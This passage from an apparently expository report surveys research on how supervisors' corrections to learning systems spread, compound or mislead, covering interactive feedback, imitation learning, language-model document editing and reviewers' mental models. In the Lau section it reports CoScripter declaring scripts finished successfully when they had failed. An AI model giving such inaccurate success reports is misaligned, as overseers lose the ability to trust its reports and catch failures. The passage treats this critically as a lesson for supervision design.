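Some students' loops stopped one term too early, at $n-1$. MistakeBrowser changed the loop to run from 2 to $n$, which restores the last term but drops the first. The tests missed this because the first term was 1 in every test, so leaving it out did not change the product. For the first three square numbers, $1\times4\times9$ and $4\times9$ both give 36. But for the sequence 2, 3, 4, the repaired program gives 12 instead of 24.

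One teacher noticed the missing term and rejected the repair for the entire group. The groups that teachers saw held dozens of programs, and the largest averaged 109, so accepting the repair would have misled many students at once. But because one rule had produced all of these repairs, a teacher who understood one could judge the rest and reject them all at once.

### Approving every change

A more cautious design lets a correction spread only as a proposal. *REVA* (Tang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to comments that a language model drafts for each student. When a teacher revises one comment, REVA infers the aim of the revision, finds other students whose code and comments fit the same pattern, and drafts a matching revision for each. The teacher accepts or rejects each draft when they reach that student.

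Twelve instructors spent 20 minutes with REVA and 20 minutes with a reduced version that lacked both propagation and the filters for grouping similar cases. They made an average of 44 revisions with REVA and 26 with the reduced version. Tang and colleagues then checked a sample of the finished comments against the misconceptions in the students' code. Recall, the share of those misconceptions that the comments covered, was 0.86 with REVA and 0.55 with the reduced version. Precision, which falls when a comment describes a problem the student doesn't have, was 0.90 with REVA and 0.71 with the reduced version. Because the reduced version lacked two features, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from propagation.

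This approach produces better comments but barely increases how many a person can handle. The instructors finished about 21 comments with REVA and 19 without it. Each comment took about 80 seconds with REVA, and at that rate 10,000 letters would take about 220 hours. Approval can stop a faulty correction from spreading only if the supervisor reads every letter and recognizes the fault.

Proposed revisions can also influence where reviewers look for problems. Tang and colleagues observed that some instructors stopped assessing each student's code from scratch and used the revisions as a guide instead. This helps them find known problems faster but may make them more likely to miss new ones.

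### Many small corrections that add up badly

Sometimes no single correction is at fault. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with machine learning experience to improve a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The program had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases as clues. Each participant went through 56 of these clues, deciding whether the program should keep or drop each one. For each clue, the screen showed ten examples of its use and the program's score with and without it. Whenever a participant dropped a clue, the program retrained before showing the next.

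The score was F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues calculated the on-screen score from a development set of 100 reviews. They also had a held-out set of 2,500 reviews, whose results the participants never saw.

| Reviews used for the score | Before | After 56 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 behind the on-screen score | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| The 2,500 held out | 0.774 | 0.763 |

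Participants would have seen a clear improvement, but it did not carry over to other reviews. The small drop on the held-out set was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the experiment gives no firm evidence that the decisions did harm. Wu and colleagues go further than this in their discussion, where they write that the practitioners degraded the model. The result supports the more modest statement that an hour or so of expert attention to such details may achieve nothing while the screen reports progress. (Their participants took 17 minutes on average, so the waste in this case was smaller.)

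The explanation is overfitting. A gain of 0.04 on 100 reviews means roughly four more reviews classified correctly, and a clue can easily help or hurt with a few reviews by chance. Each decision that follows the on-screen score looks sensible at the time but fits the program a little more closely to those 100 reviews. Wu and colleagues estimated, though, that a word's emotional tone influenced participants' decisions about three times as much as the score did. Participants could not tell from the score or their sense of the word how the program would do without that word on thousands of other reviews, where other words might carry the same information.

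To see whether this was limited to one program, Wu and colleagues simulated users 97,200 times with three datasets, three learning algorithms and several ways of making decisions. None of the decision rules, whether based on the score, the word's tone or both, improved held-out results overall. The simulated decisions helped slightly when there were 500 reviews or messages to divide between training and development but hurt slightly when there were 5,000, so a person's knowledge is more useful to a program that has less data to learn from.

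Wu and colleagues studied only one activity, choosing which words a text classifier should use, and they say they are not claiming that interactive machine learning fails. Their participants had no stake in the program and were told little about how it worked, and the program applied every decision literally. In an earlier study they cite, Kulesza and colleagues gave users explanations of the program's reasoning, and performance generally rose as those users gave more feedback.

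Still, a supervisor could easily repeat the pattern with the letters by adjusting the rules until the same 20 all look right, which fits the rules to those 20. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues suggest that a system could show how a change affects the whole collection, treat each decision as uncertain evidence, or use a "reusable holdout". A reusable holdout allows repeated testing on one set of examples while limiting how much each test reveals about them.

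### Separating what the person knew from what the screen showed

Feedback can mislead a system even when a person gives it only once. If the system first shows the person its own estimate, the person's answer will partly repeat that estimate. If the system then treats the answer as independent evidence, it uses its training data twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, developed a way to remove the repetition.

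Their system predicted star ratings from the text of product reviews. It showed users 70 keywords, each with its own estimate of the probability that the word was relevant to the rating, and users could change the estimate by moving a slider. Suppose the system shows a probability $p$ and the user answers $r$. If the user combined the estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem, the weight of that knowledge is the ratio of the odds after and before:

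$$\frac{r/(1-r)}{p/(1-p)}$$

In the published averages, the system showed users an estimate of 0.89 for "best" and they answered 0.90. The odds ratio is 1.1, so they added almost no information. For "recommend", it showed 0.16 and they answered 0.74. That odds ratio is about 15, so they knew something the system had not learned from its data. If the system treated the 0.90 for "best" as independent evidence, it would raise its estimate from 0.89 to almost 0.99. If it first removed the information users were repeating, the estimate would rise only to 0.90.

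In a test with new reviews, the prediction error was 1.835 without feedback, 1.744 with the users' answers taken at face value, and 1.705 after the adjustment. The adjustment reduced the error for all 22 people who used this version.

Here the feedback itself helped, which seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, but the different conditions probably explain much of this. Daee and colleagues had only 500 training reviews for 824 possible keywords, so users had plenty to add. The users also gave graded answers in a single round, and the system weighed each answer against the data instead of automatically accepting it.

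The adjustment requires a record of what the user saw and a reasonable model of how it influenced them. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people are not consistently rational in this way, and that their answers tend to shift toward a number already on the screen. A supervisor who edits a draft is similarly influenced by it, and leaves much of the system's wording in place because it is good enough. A system that learns from the finished text as though the supervisor had written it all will become more confident in its own habits.

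### Mistakes that change what comes next

A false date in one letter has no effect on the next, so the number of errors grows in proportion to the number of letters. But when an agent drives a car or edits a shared document, each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one.

Researchers first studied this in imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two bounds on the cost of the program's mistakes. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task, and suppose each step costs at most 1. If the program disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert encounters, the extra cost over the whole task is at most

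$$T^2\varepsilon$$

The square comes from cases in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows. If the error rate averages $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, all the errors could fall on the first step. The program would then start wrongly in a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of its attempts, and each wrong start can ruin all $T$ steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, one attempt in ten would start wrongly and have all 100 steps ruined, for an average of 10 ruined steps per attempt.

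The other bound applies if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the program itself encounters, including those it reaches through its own mistakes. The extra cost is then at most

$$uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first. The table gives both for an error rate of 0.1%.

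| Steps in the task | $T^2\varepsilon$ | $uT\varepsilon$ with $u=1$ | $uT\varepsilon$ with $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |

To get the better bound, the expert has to correct the program in the situations where its mistakes lead. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, collects such corrections in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the program learns from the demonstration.
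2. The program attempts the task on its own.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each situation the program reached.
4. The program retrains on all the corrections so far and tries again.

In one test, the program steered a kart around a video-game track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off. More laps of expert driving did not help, because the expert stayed on the track and the laps, nearly all alike, did not show how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Correcting a language-model agent partway through a job that is going wrong might likewise help more than giving it another perfect example.

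These are worst-case bounds, and later theory has refined them. According to the summary in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound more mildly when the program chooses from a fixed set of actions, and a different training objective can remove the harmful dependence on task length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that earlier experiments favoring methods like DAgger seldom isolated the effect of the training objective, so some of these methods' advantage may have other causes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that is stable by itself. Language models choose from a fixed vocabulary, so the milder results seem more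 applicable to them.

### Language models that read their own errors

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never recovers from an error, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half after 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that this estimate can be too optimistic because the error rate rises during the task.

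In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named the words one after another and asked for a running total. To find out why accuracy fell over the course of the task, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history contained no errors, so the length of the task also mattered. Larger models were just as susceptible to their own errors, but models that reason before they answer were not.

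If a model has this weakness, a supervisor should remove faulty outputs from the conversation, because the model still reads the errors when a correction is only added below them. How quickly errors build up also depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an accurate count because they only had to add one at each step, whereas the models Sinha and colleagues tested failed to keep an accurate running total.

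Reasoning models can still pass on errors through the documents they edit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split a set of accounts into separate files by expense type, then merge them again by date. A perfect model would return the original document. Each edit took place in a new session, so only the document could carry an error forward.

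The three best of 19 models preserved 94% to 97% of the content after two edits and 72% to 81% after twenty. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the document indicated where they were. Early results also did not reliably predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had preserved similar amounts after two edits, 91.5% and 91.1%, but by the end GPT 5 had preserved 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 64.1%.

The damage in Laban and colleagues' figures accumulates but doesn't accelerate, although they describe these errors as compounding. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points over the first two edits and only 0.6 over the last two. Part of the slowdown may be due to the test, which repeated some edits because most documents had fewer than ten pairs. The results date from April 2026, and newer models probably preserve more. But a supervisor who corrects a document halfway through such a series can't assume that the rest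 is unchanged.

### A correction that breaks what already worked

*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) measures both what a shared correction repairs and what it breaks. The researchers left a robot's controller unchanged and trained a second program, the editor, to adjust the robot's movements. All the tests took place in simulation, and the editor learned from demonstrations of the tasks and its own trial and error rather than from a supervisor's corrections. The study still addresses a question that supervisors face, which is what happens when corrections from some tasks affect others.

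Huang and colleagues trained three types of editor on 112 tasks and tested them on 18 others. The controller succeeded in 23.3% of attempts at the new tasks on its own, and in 50.0% to 57.6% with an editor. The researchers ran each attempt with and without the editor from the same starting position, so they could count how many failures the editor turned into successes and how many successes it turned into failures.

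The editors spoiled 4.9% to 10.2% of all attempts, and 21% to 44% of the attempts in which the controller succeeded alone. The second range is higher because an editor can spoil only an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, and the controller seldom succeeded alone. Some of this is chance, because a second run of the controller alone failed in about 9% of the attempts that had succeeded the first time.

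The editors did harm mostly on tasks that the controller could already do. On the nine tasks that it almost never managed, they raised success by 31 to 42 percentage points and spoiled at most 2% of attempts. On the five tasks that it managed at least half the time, two editors still raised success by 15 to 18 points, but the third lowered it by 2. Two of the editors reduced success on one of these five tasks, placing wine on a cabinet, from 55% to between 22% and 24%.

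Training on more tasks reduced the harm. The table shows the results for one type of editor, the one that did the most harm.

| Tasks in training | Success on those tasks | Success on the 18 new tasks | New-task attempts rescued | New-task attempts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 22.8% |
| 16 | 85.6% | 23.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 112 | 93.6% | 50.0% | 36.8% | 10.2% |

The editor trained on two tasks was excellent at both but ruined performance on nearly all others. Someone who tested it only on those two would have had no reason to prefer the editor trained on 112. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different robot and simulator. Their editor, trained on four tasks, raised the success rate on those tasks from 74.6% to 84.1% but lowered it on 12 others from 71.0% to 25.2%.

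One reason may be that the editors relied on the camera image and made little use of the written instruction for each task. Giving them a different instruction changed the success rate by less than two points. If two tasks look alike but call for different movements, such an editor has much the same problem as a system that reads a date without checking which office sent the letter.

Smaller corrections did less harm. When Huang and colleagues applied only half of each adjustment, all three editors trained on 112 tasks spoiled fewer attempts, and overall success rose by 3 to 9 points. Halving was not enough for the editor trained on four tasks, whose share of spoiled attempts on other tasks fell only from 48.3% to 40.5%. All of these editors were active at every step of every task, so they didn't test the simplest protection, which is to switch the correction off where the controller already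 does well.

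## What supervisors believe the system has learned

A person can narrow or withdraw a harmful correction only after noticing the harm, and people rarely look for harm they don't expect. What a supervisor expects depends on their mental model of the system, which here means their ability to predict how it will handle outputs they haven't seen. They can make such predictions without knowing how the system works inside. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, write that a functional understanding is often enough for people to work with a system, although a deeper understanding of how it operates would be ideal.

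Suppose the letter-writing system has learned the month-first rule. Three supervisors who made the same edit might hold different beliefs about it.

| Belief about the system | Expected result for a British "7/9/2026" | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| It spells out dates | The right date, if the question comes up at all | Open a few more letters at random |
| It reads every date month first | July 9, 2026 (wrong) | Correct a British letter |
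| It follows each office's order | September 7, 2026 | Stop checking dates |

Only the second belief is true, and only the second supervisor has a reason to open a British letter.

### A script that reported success

*Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) draws lessons from SMARTedit and two later systems. One of them, CoScripter, records what a user does on websites as a list of steps in language close to ordinary English, so that other people can read, change and run the script. The steps have no formal syntax, so CoScripter has to guess what each one means. A wrong guess in the middle usually made the rest of the script go wrong. CoScripter then reported that the script had finished successfully, which confused users whose task was still undone. Lau observed that few users watched closely enough to notice such failures.

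These users could read every step, so they probably had a fair idea of what the script was supposed to do. But nothing showed them how CoScripter would interpret the steps on a particular page, and the success message hid the difference between what the script was supposed to do and what it did.

The other system, Sheepdog, learned to repair the settings of Windows computers from recordings of experts at work. It stored each procedure as a hidden Markov model, a network of states with probabilities for moving between them, and users could find out what a procedure would do only by running it. System administrators worried that a procedure they made for a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau argues that even a hypothetical 99% accuracy would not keep users' trust if the remaining 1% could be destructive. At that accuracy, an administrator who sent a procedure to 1,000 computers would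 have to expect about ten failures, without knowing which computers would be affected.

SMARTedit described what it had learned, but its users complained about instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which makes text bold. They would have preferred summaries like "delete all hyperlinks". Such summaries are easier to read but can leave out an important detail. For example, "Spell out the dates" is a clear summary of the month-first rule, but it doesn't mention the order of month and day, so it would reassure a supervisor who should be worried about the rule.

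Lau's evidence comes from user studies and informal feedback, without counts, so it identifies problems without showing how common they were.

### What people leave out when they teach

A supervisor can misunderstand the system before it has learned anything, because people don't notice how much of a task depends on knowledge in their own heads. McDaniel's *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work* notes that a behavior may depend on facts the user never shows, and that users are often unaware of these facts or assume they are obvious. For example, a chess bishop's appearance doesn't suggest that it moves only diagonally. The sender's office is another hidden fact. Someone who knows the company may glance at the address and read the date correctly without realizing that they used the address.

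McDaniel's own system, Gamut, lets people build video games by demonstration. Users can draw objects to stand for hidden facts and highlight whatever matters at the moment, such as the path a character should follow. This helps people who know what the rule depends on, but McDaniel warns that if the user doesn't know how a behavior works, the system won't learn it.

In *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example*, Lee (2017) tested how well people with little or no programming experience can teach by example. Of 161 people who started the online study, 30 finished its six tutorials and five main tasks. They typed inputs, outputs and any intermediate steps into a table until the system found exactly one program for each step. Lee counted 246 mistakes in their 150 attempts at the main tasks, and 63 of those mistakes remained when the person gave up.

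The most common mistake, in 92 cases, was leaving out an intermediate step. Another 29 cases involved ambiguous examples. One task was to keep the numbers that are not divisible by 4, and it came with an example turning "1, 4, 5" into "1, 5", which also fits the rule "keep the odd numbers". Adding a 2 to the input would rule that out, but eight participants needed several attempts, and three of them gave up. In another task, turning "1, -1" into "-1, 1" could mean sorting the list or reversing it. The person who gives such an example has only one rule in mind, so it doesn't look ambiguous to them. Five participants typed formulas such as "are>2" where the system could only use example values.

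Lee also compared two kinds of feedback. One group saw only how many programs fitted each step. The other also received a guess at what had gone wrong, such as a reminder that filtering a list needs an extra step. Success rates on the five main tasks were 27% to 67% in the first group and 67% to 100% in the second. But most people had dropped out, so the two groups of finishers may have differed for other reasons. A second experiment, with 133 people and more elaborate messages, found no significant effect on how far participants got or how many tasks they solved, although those who received the fullest messages rated the feedback as more helpful than those who received none. Lee suspects the busier screen may have led people to ignore the messages.

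### Explanations that people can act on

If supervisors can't easily work out what a system has learned, the system could show them. Kulesza and colleagues tried this with EluciDebug, which sorts email into work and personal messages. As Teso and colleagues describe it, EluciDebug displays how much each word contributes to a decision and lets the user change those contributions. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from the words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ in a message:

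$$\log\frac{P(\text{work}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(\text{personal}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}=\log\frac{P(\text{work})}{P(\text{personal})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{work})}{P(w_i\mid\text{personal})}$$

The first term on the right reflects how common the two kinds of message are, and each later term is one word's contribution. The explanation can be exact because the decision is the sum of these terms.

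Teso and colleagues give the example of a message about baseball from a user's coworker. If the user only labels it "personal", the system may conclude that the coworker's name is a sign of personal mail. Suppose instead the user can see that the name is five times as common in work messages, that "baseball" is twice as common in personal ones, and that the two kinds of message are equally frequent. The odds are then 5 to 2 in favor of work. If the user raises the weight of "baseball" from two to ten, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of personal, and the classification of the coworker's other messages doesn't change. According to Teso and colleagues, EluciDebug helped users understand the system better and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

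Kulesza and colleagues also proposed principles for such explanations. An explanation should not oversimplify the system's reasoning, omit anything important to its decisions, or overwhelm the user. These aims conflict when a decision depends on more than a few things. For example, an accurate list of the five most influential words could omit a sixth word that caused the error. Teso and colleagues conclude that no general method yet satisfies all the principles.

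Another principle is that a system should always honor feedback, because people may stop giving feedback if the system ignores it. This is hard to follow for a system that guards against faulty corrections by giving some of them little weight. The principles also include showing users what effect their feedback had, so the system could at least explain why a correction had changed so little.

### Explanations that mostly raise confidence

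A language model writes an explanation of its own answer as it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the process behind the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a test of whether such explanations improve people's mental models. In the test, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

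Each accuracy figure is based on 700 questions, so a two-point gain could easily be chance. Predictions were worst for questions that reversed an assumption in the original, where accuracy rose from 36% to 40%. GPT-4 is an old model, and the participants predicted answers without having corrected anything. But supervisors do need to predict a model's answers, and the experiment suggests that explanations can make people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions much more accurate. Clarifying questions in FlashProg had a similar limitation.

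In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people inspect what a system has learned and then correct it. Twenty soccer players with no programming background wore mixed-reality headsets and taught the system tactics by acting them out while talking. A model that processes images and text turned each recording into a program. The system showed its logic as a flow chart and had an avatar perform the tactic while explaining each move. Sixteen players gave one round of feedback, three gave two, and one gave none.

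Participants scored the avatar's performance for correctness against a list of requirements. They also drew the flow chart they had intended, and the researchers measured completeness as the share of its boxes and arrows that appeared in the system's chart.

| Measure | Result of feedback | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | up 16.7 points on average | 0.03 |
| Correctness | up 6.9 points on average | 0.10 |
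| "The flow chart reflected what I intended" (1 to 7) | from 4.7 to 5.4 | 0.03 |
| "Accurate enough to teach someone else" (1 to 7) | from 3.5 to 4.6 | 0.01 |

The participants' impressions improved more reliably than the avatar's play. Eighteen of the 20 said that the system was easy to correct, but seven improved on neither completeness nor correctness. At least five people therefore found the system easy to correct even though their corrections had no measurable benefit.

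Several of those failures came from wrong beliefs about the system. In two cases, participants relied on something they had said while teaching, but the model that repaired the program did not receive the original recording. One of them ended a comment with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short at that point. Two others tried to make the avatar run in a curve, which the programming language could not express, so feedback could not have fixed the program. Four programs froze while waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system didn't show which one.

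In the first round of teaching, one player stood at the side of the field, close to a teammate, and said to "move around here" to lure an opponent away. The model learned to move to the side but not to stay near the teammate, which the player had shown but not said. Of the ten people whose first programs scored above 80% on at least one measure, nine had explained the purpose of their actions, and seven had described more than one way the play could unfold. Kim and colleagues noticed this pattern afterward and did not test it, but it fits McDaniel's point about hidden facts.

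### How correcting affects the supervisor's judgment

Correcting a system can itself distort a person's view of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. One group corrected the boxes and believed the system would learn from this between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong. The researchers had in fact prepared all the results beforehand, including 18 errors. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

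People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less (p < 0.01 for both), whether the system was getting better or worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error takes time and effort, which makes it easier to remember than results that needed no correction.

Among people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system had used their input correctly than those who saw it stay level (p < 0.05), although the system had used none of their input. A supervisor can make the same mistake when a correction happens to come before a run of easy letters.

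A follow-up study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), tested the effect of correcting the system separately from the effect of believing that it was learning. The first experiment had 107 participants and kept the system's accuracy at 80% throughout. Believing that the system was learning had no detectable effect. Participants who corrected the boxes took a more negative view of how the system had changed. The difference in their estimates of its accuracy just missed significance, and the difference in their trust was not significant, although the abstract says that correcting lowered both. Two of the four groups were carried over from the 2020 study, so this was only partly a new test.

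Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants also chose the words that best indicated a passage's subject. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy. All groups, including people who gave no feedback, thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the earlier experiment with faces, accuracy was also constant, but people thought it was declining.

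Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since people can disagree about which words matter most but not about whether a face is there. That may be right, but the tasks also differed in material, length and on-screen explanations, and each passage did have a correct subject. It is safer to conclude that people can see a trend in either direction when nothing has changed.

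These experiments measured overall impressions, which are only a small part of a mental model. A supervisor could correctly estimate that about 3% of the 10,000 letters contain a false date without knowing that all the letters with false dates are British.

### When the system misjudges its teacher

The system can also be wrong about the supervisor. A learner that treats every example as a deliberate lesson draws stronger conclusions than one that takes examples at face value, as happened when a user capitalized "apples" on the shopping list. Milli and Dragan (2019) ask in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* which assumption is safer when the designer doesn't know how people will behave.

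In one example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who simply wants to get somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who wants to teach the robot would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees a person use the pavement. If it assumes the person was just trying to get somewhere, it puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two in three. If it assumes the person was teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and that certainty is unjustified if the person was just trying to get somewhere.

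Milli and Dragan prove that the second kind of mistake is never the better one to make. Let $H_0$ be a person who acts literally and $H_1$ a person who teaches. Let $R_0$ be a robot that assumes literal behavior and $R_1$ a robot that assumes teaching. If $U$ is a payoff that the person and the robot share, such as the accuracy of what the robot infers, then

$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1)$$

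The first inequality holds because $R_0$ is by definition the best response to a literal person. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The last holds because $R_1$ is the best response to a teacher. A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that mistakes literal behavior for teaching.

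They then used data from 60 people moving through a grid of colored tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch. A simulated robot had to infer from their moves which of three colors were safe. As the proof predicts, a robot that wrongly assumed people were teaching did significantly worse than one that wrongly assumed they were not. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were not did slightly better, though not significantly.

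Part of the reason is that people differ. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. But in simulations with that mix of people, the robot that assumed they were teaching still did better, so real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too.

A more accurate model of the teacher would not necessarily help. Milli and Dragan construct a small example with two models of how people choose demonstrations. One makes the observed demonstrations four times as probable as the other does, yet it is worse for inferring what people wanted from them. This can happen because a model may predict behavior well in cases that reveal little about the goal.

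These results are another reason for a system not to infer anything from which letters a supervisor happened to correct. Milli and Dragan suggest working on making systems easier to teach. People may need that help, since Lee's participants struggled to think of the number 2.

### Standards that shift during review

Reviewing outputs changes what people want from them, so even a system that has learned exactly what the corrections expressed can fail to do what its supervisor now wants. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes this in a study of nine practitioners who build products with language models. GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The participants graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen searched for automatic checks that matched their grades.

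Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. The researchers call this "criteria drift". One of the two also twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so the grades look more settled than the person's opinion was.

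A learner can't easily tell a change in the supervisor's standards from a grading mistake. If it treats the early grades as fixed, a strict version space will exclude the rule the supervisor now prefers. If it lets new grades override old ones, it may discard a standard that still holds for other outputs. Dating each correction would help a little, but only the supervisor can say which earlier corrections still apply.

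People also disagreed about what a criterion meant. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hash character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant worked out the stricter criterion only after grading several outputs.

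The participants' beliefs about the checks also determined where they looked for errors. When they reviewed the results on outputs they had not graded, eight of the nine mostly looked at those that a check had rejected, which reveals checks that are too strict. Only one went through the outputs one at a time, which can also reveal bad outputs that passed every check.

The researchers doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if they had more time, because the criteria depended on the outputs. Looking at some outputs before choosing criteria does seem to help. Both participants who graded some first found this useful, and one who hadn't said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

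## Checking whether a correction generalized wrongly

Reading 20 outputs may settle what a supervisor wants, but it is a poor way to find out what a correction has done to the other 9,980. A good check should also turn up problems the supervisor doesn't suspect. For the letters, it could have five steps, and nobody should send a letter until the last one is done:

1. Compare each letter with its original and list what changed.
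2. Look at the letters that differ most from the rest.
3. Read a random sample, with the original figures and the sender's office in view.
4. Test the rule on letters it should change and on similar ones it should treat differently.
5. Keep the correction, narrow it or undo it.

### Listing what changed

A program can list every changed letter without checking which changes are right. Which errors appear in the list depends on which two versions the program compares. Suppose the system has applied the month-first rule and then, after a correction to "25/12/2026", starts reading the day first when the first number is above 12. Comparing the letters just before and just after the switch shows about 484 changes, all correct. The 289 false dates are missing from this list because they were already false before the switch. To find them, the supervisor has to compare the letters with the originals,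 which produces a list of 10,000 entries.

Approving 10,000 changes one at a time would work badly even if there were time for it. *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (Miller and Marshall, 2004) describes how both options in an ordinary find-and-replace command go wrong. When the command asks the user to confirm each replacement and the answer is nearly always yes, the user gets bored and starts pressing "Yes" without thinking. When it replaces everything at once, the user has to foresee everywhere the search text might appear. The paper's examples of published errors include "eLabourated" in a *Wall Street Journal* article that also mentioned the British Labour Party, "AmriCzar" in a Reuters bulletin about the Indian city of Amritsar, and "stogard" for "standard" in a Danish software manual ("og" is Danish for "and"). Miller and Marshall could not tell which option had caused these errors.

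Miller and Marshall tried grouping similar matches so that users could accept or reject a whole group at once. In early user studies, this seemed to save time on some tasks but did not make users more accurate. Users still opened every group to look for odd members. When a prototype described a group by its members' shared features, such as "just before Punctuation", users found the description unreadable. Miller and Marshall concluded that the best description of a group is its members. A list of changed dates should therefore probably show a few real letters from each group, with the old figures, the new date and the office side by side, instead of a phrase like "dates spelled out".

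### Highlighting the odd ones out

Miller and Myers (2001), in *Interactive Simultaneous Editing of Multiple Text Regions*, present an editor for repetitive changes. The user marks a set of similar passages, called records, and edits one of them, while the editor makes equivalent edits in the others. To do this, the editor has to generalize each selection. For example, if the user selects a surname in one record, it has to find the surname in every other record. In their tests, 84% of selections generalized correctly from a single example.

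For the rest, users had to notice the mistake themselves. Everyone caught the one glaring error, but none of seven people noticed when the editor selected only half of the name "Hayes-Roth". In follow-up work the same year, Miller and Myers had the editor highlight outliers, the selections least like the others, and five of eight people then caught the error.

To find outliers, the editor describes each selection by yes-or-no features, such as whether it is capitalized and what comes directly before and after it. It works out the typical value of each feature and gives more weight to features on which nearly all the selections agree. In simplified form, the distance of a selection $x$ from the typical one is

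$$d(x)=\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-m_i|$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the selection has feature $i$ and 0 if not, $m_i$ is the value that most selections have, and $w_i$ is the weight. The editor highlights the few selections with the largest distances. If a selection stops after "Hayes", for instance, a hyphen follows it, whereas most other names probably end at a space or a comma.

If highlighting made no difference, there would be about a 2% chance that all five people who noticed the error were in the group with highlighting. So the effect is probably real, but fifteen people and one error are far too few to show how large it is. Highlighting also led some users to mistake correct selections for errors and change them.

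The method assumes that most selections are correct and that the wrong ones differ from them in some feature the editor records. The letters could easily violate the second assumption, because a wrong date such as "July 9, 2026" looks like any other date. If the editor recorded only the date and the words around it, nothing would stand out. Recording the sender's address as well would make the 800 British letters stand out from the 9,200 American ones, and a supervisor who opened one of the British letters would at least remember that the British office exists.

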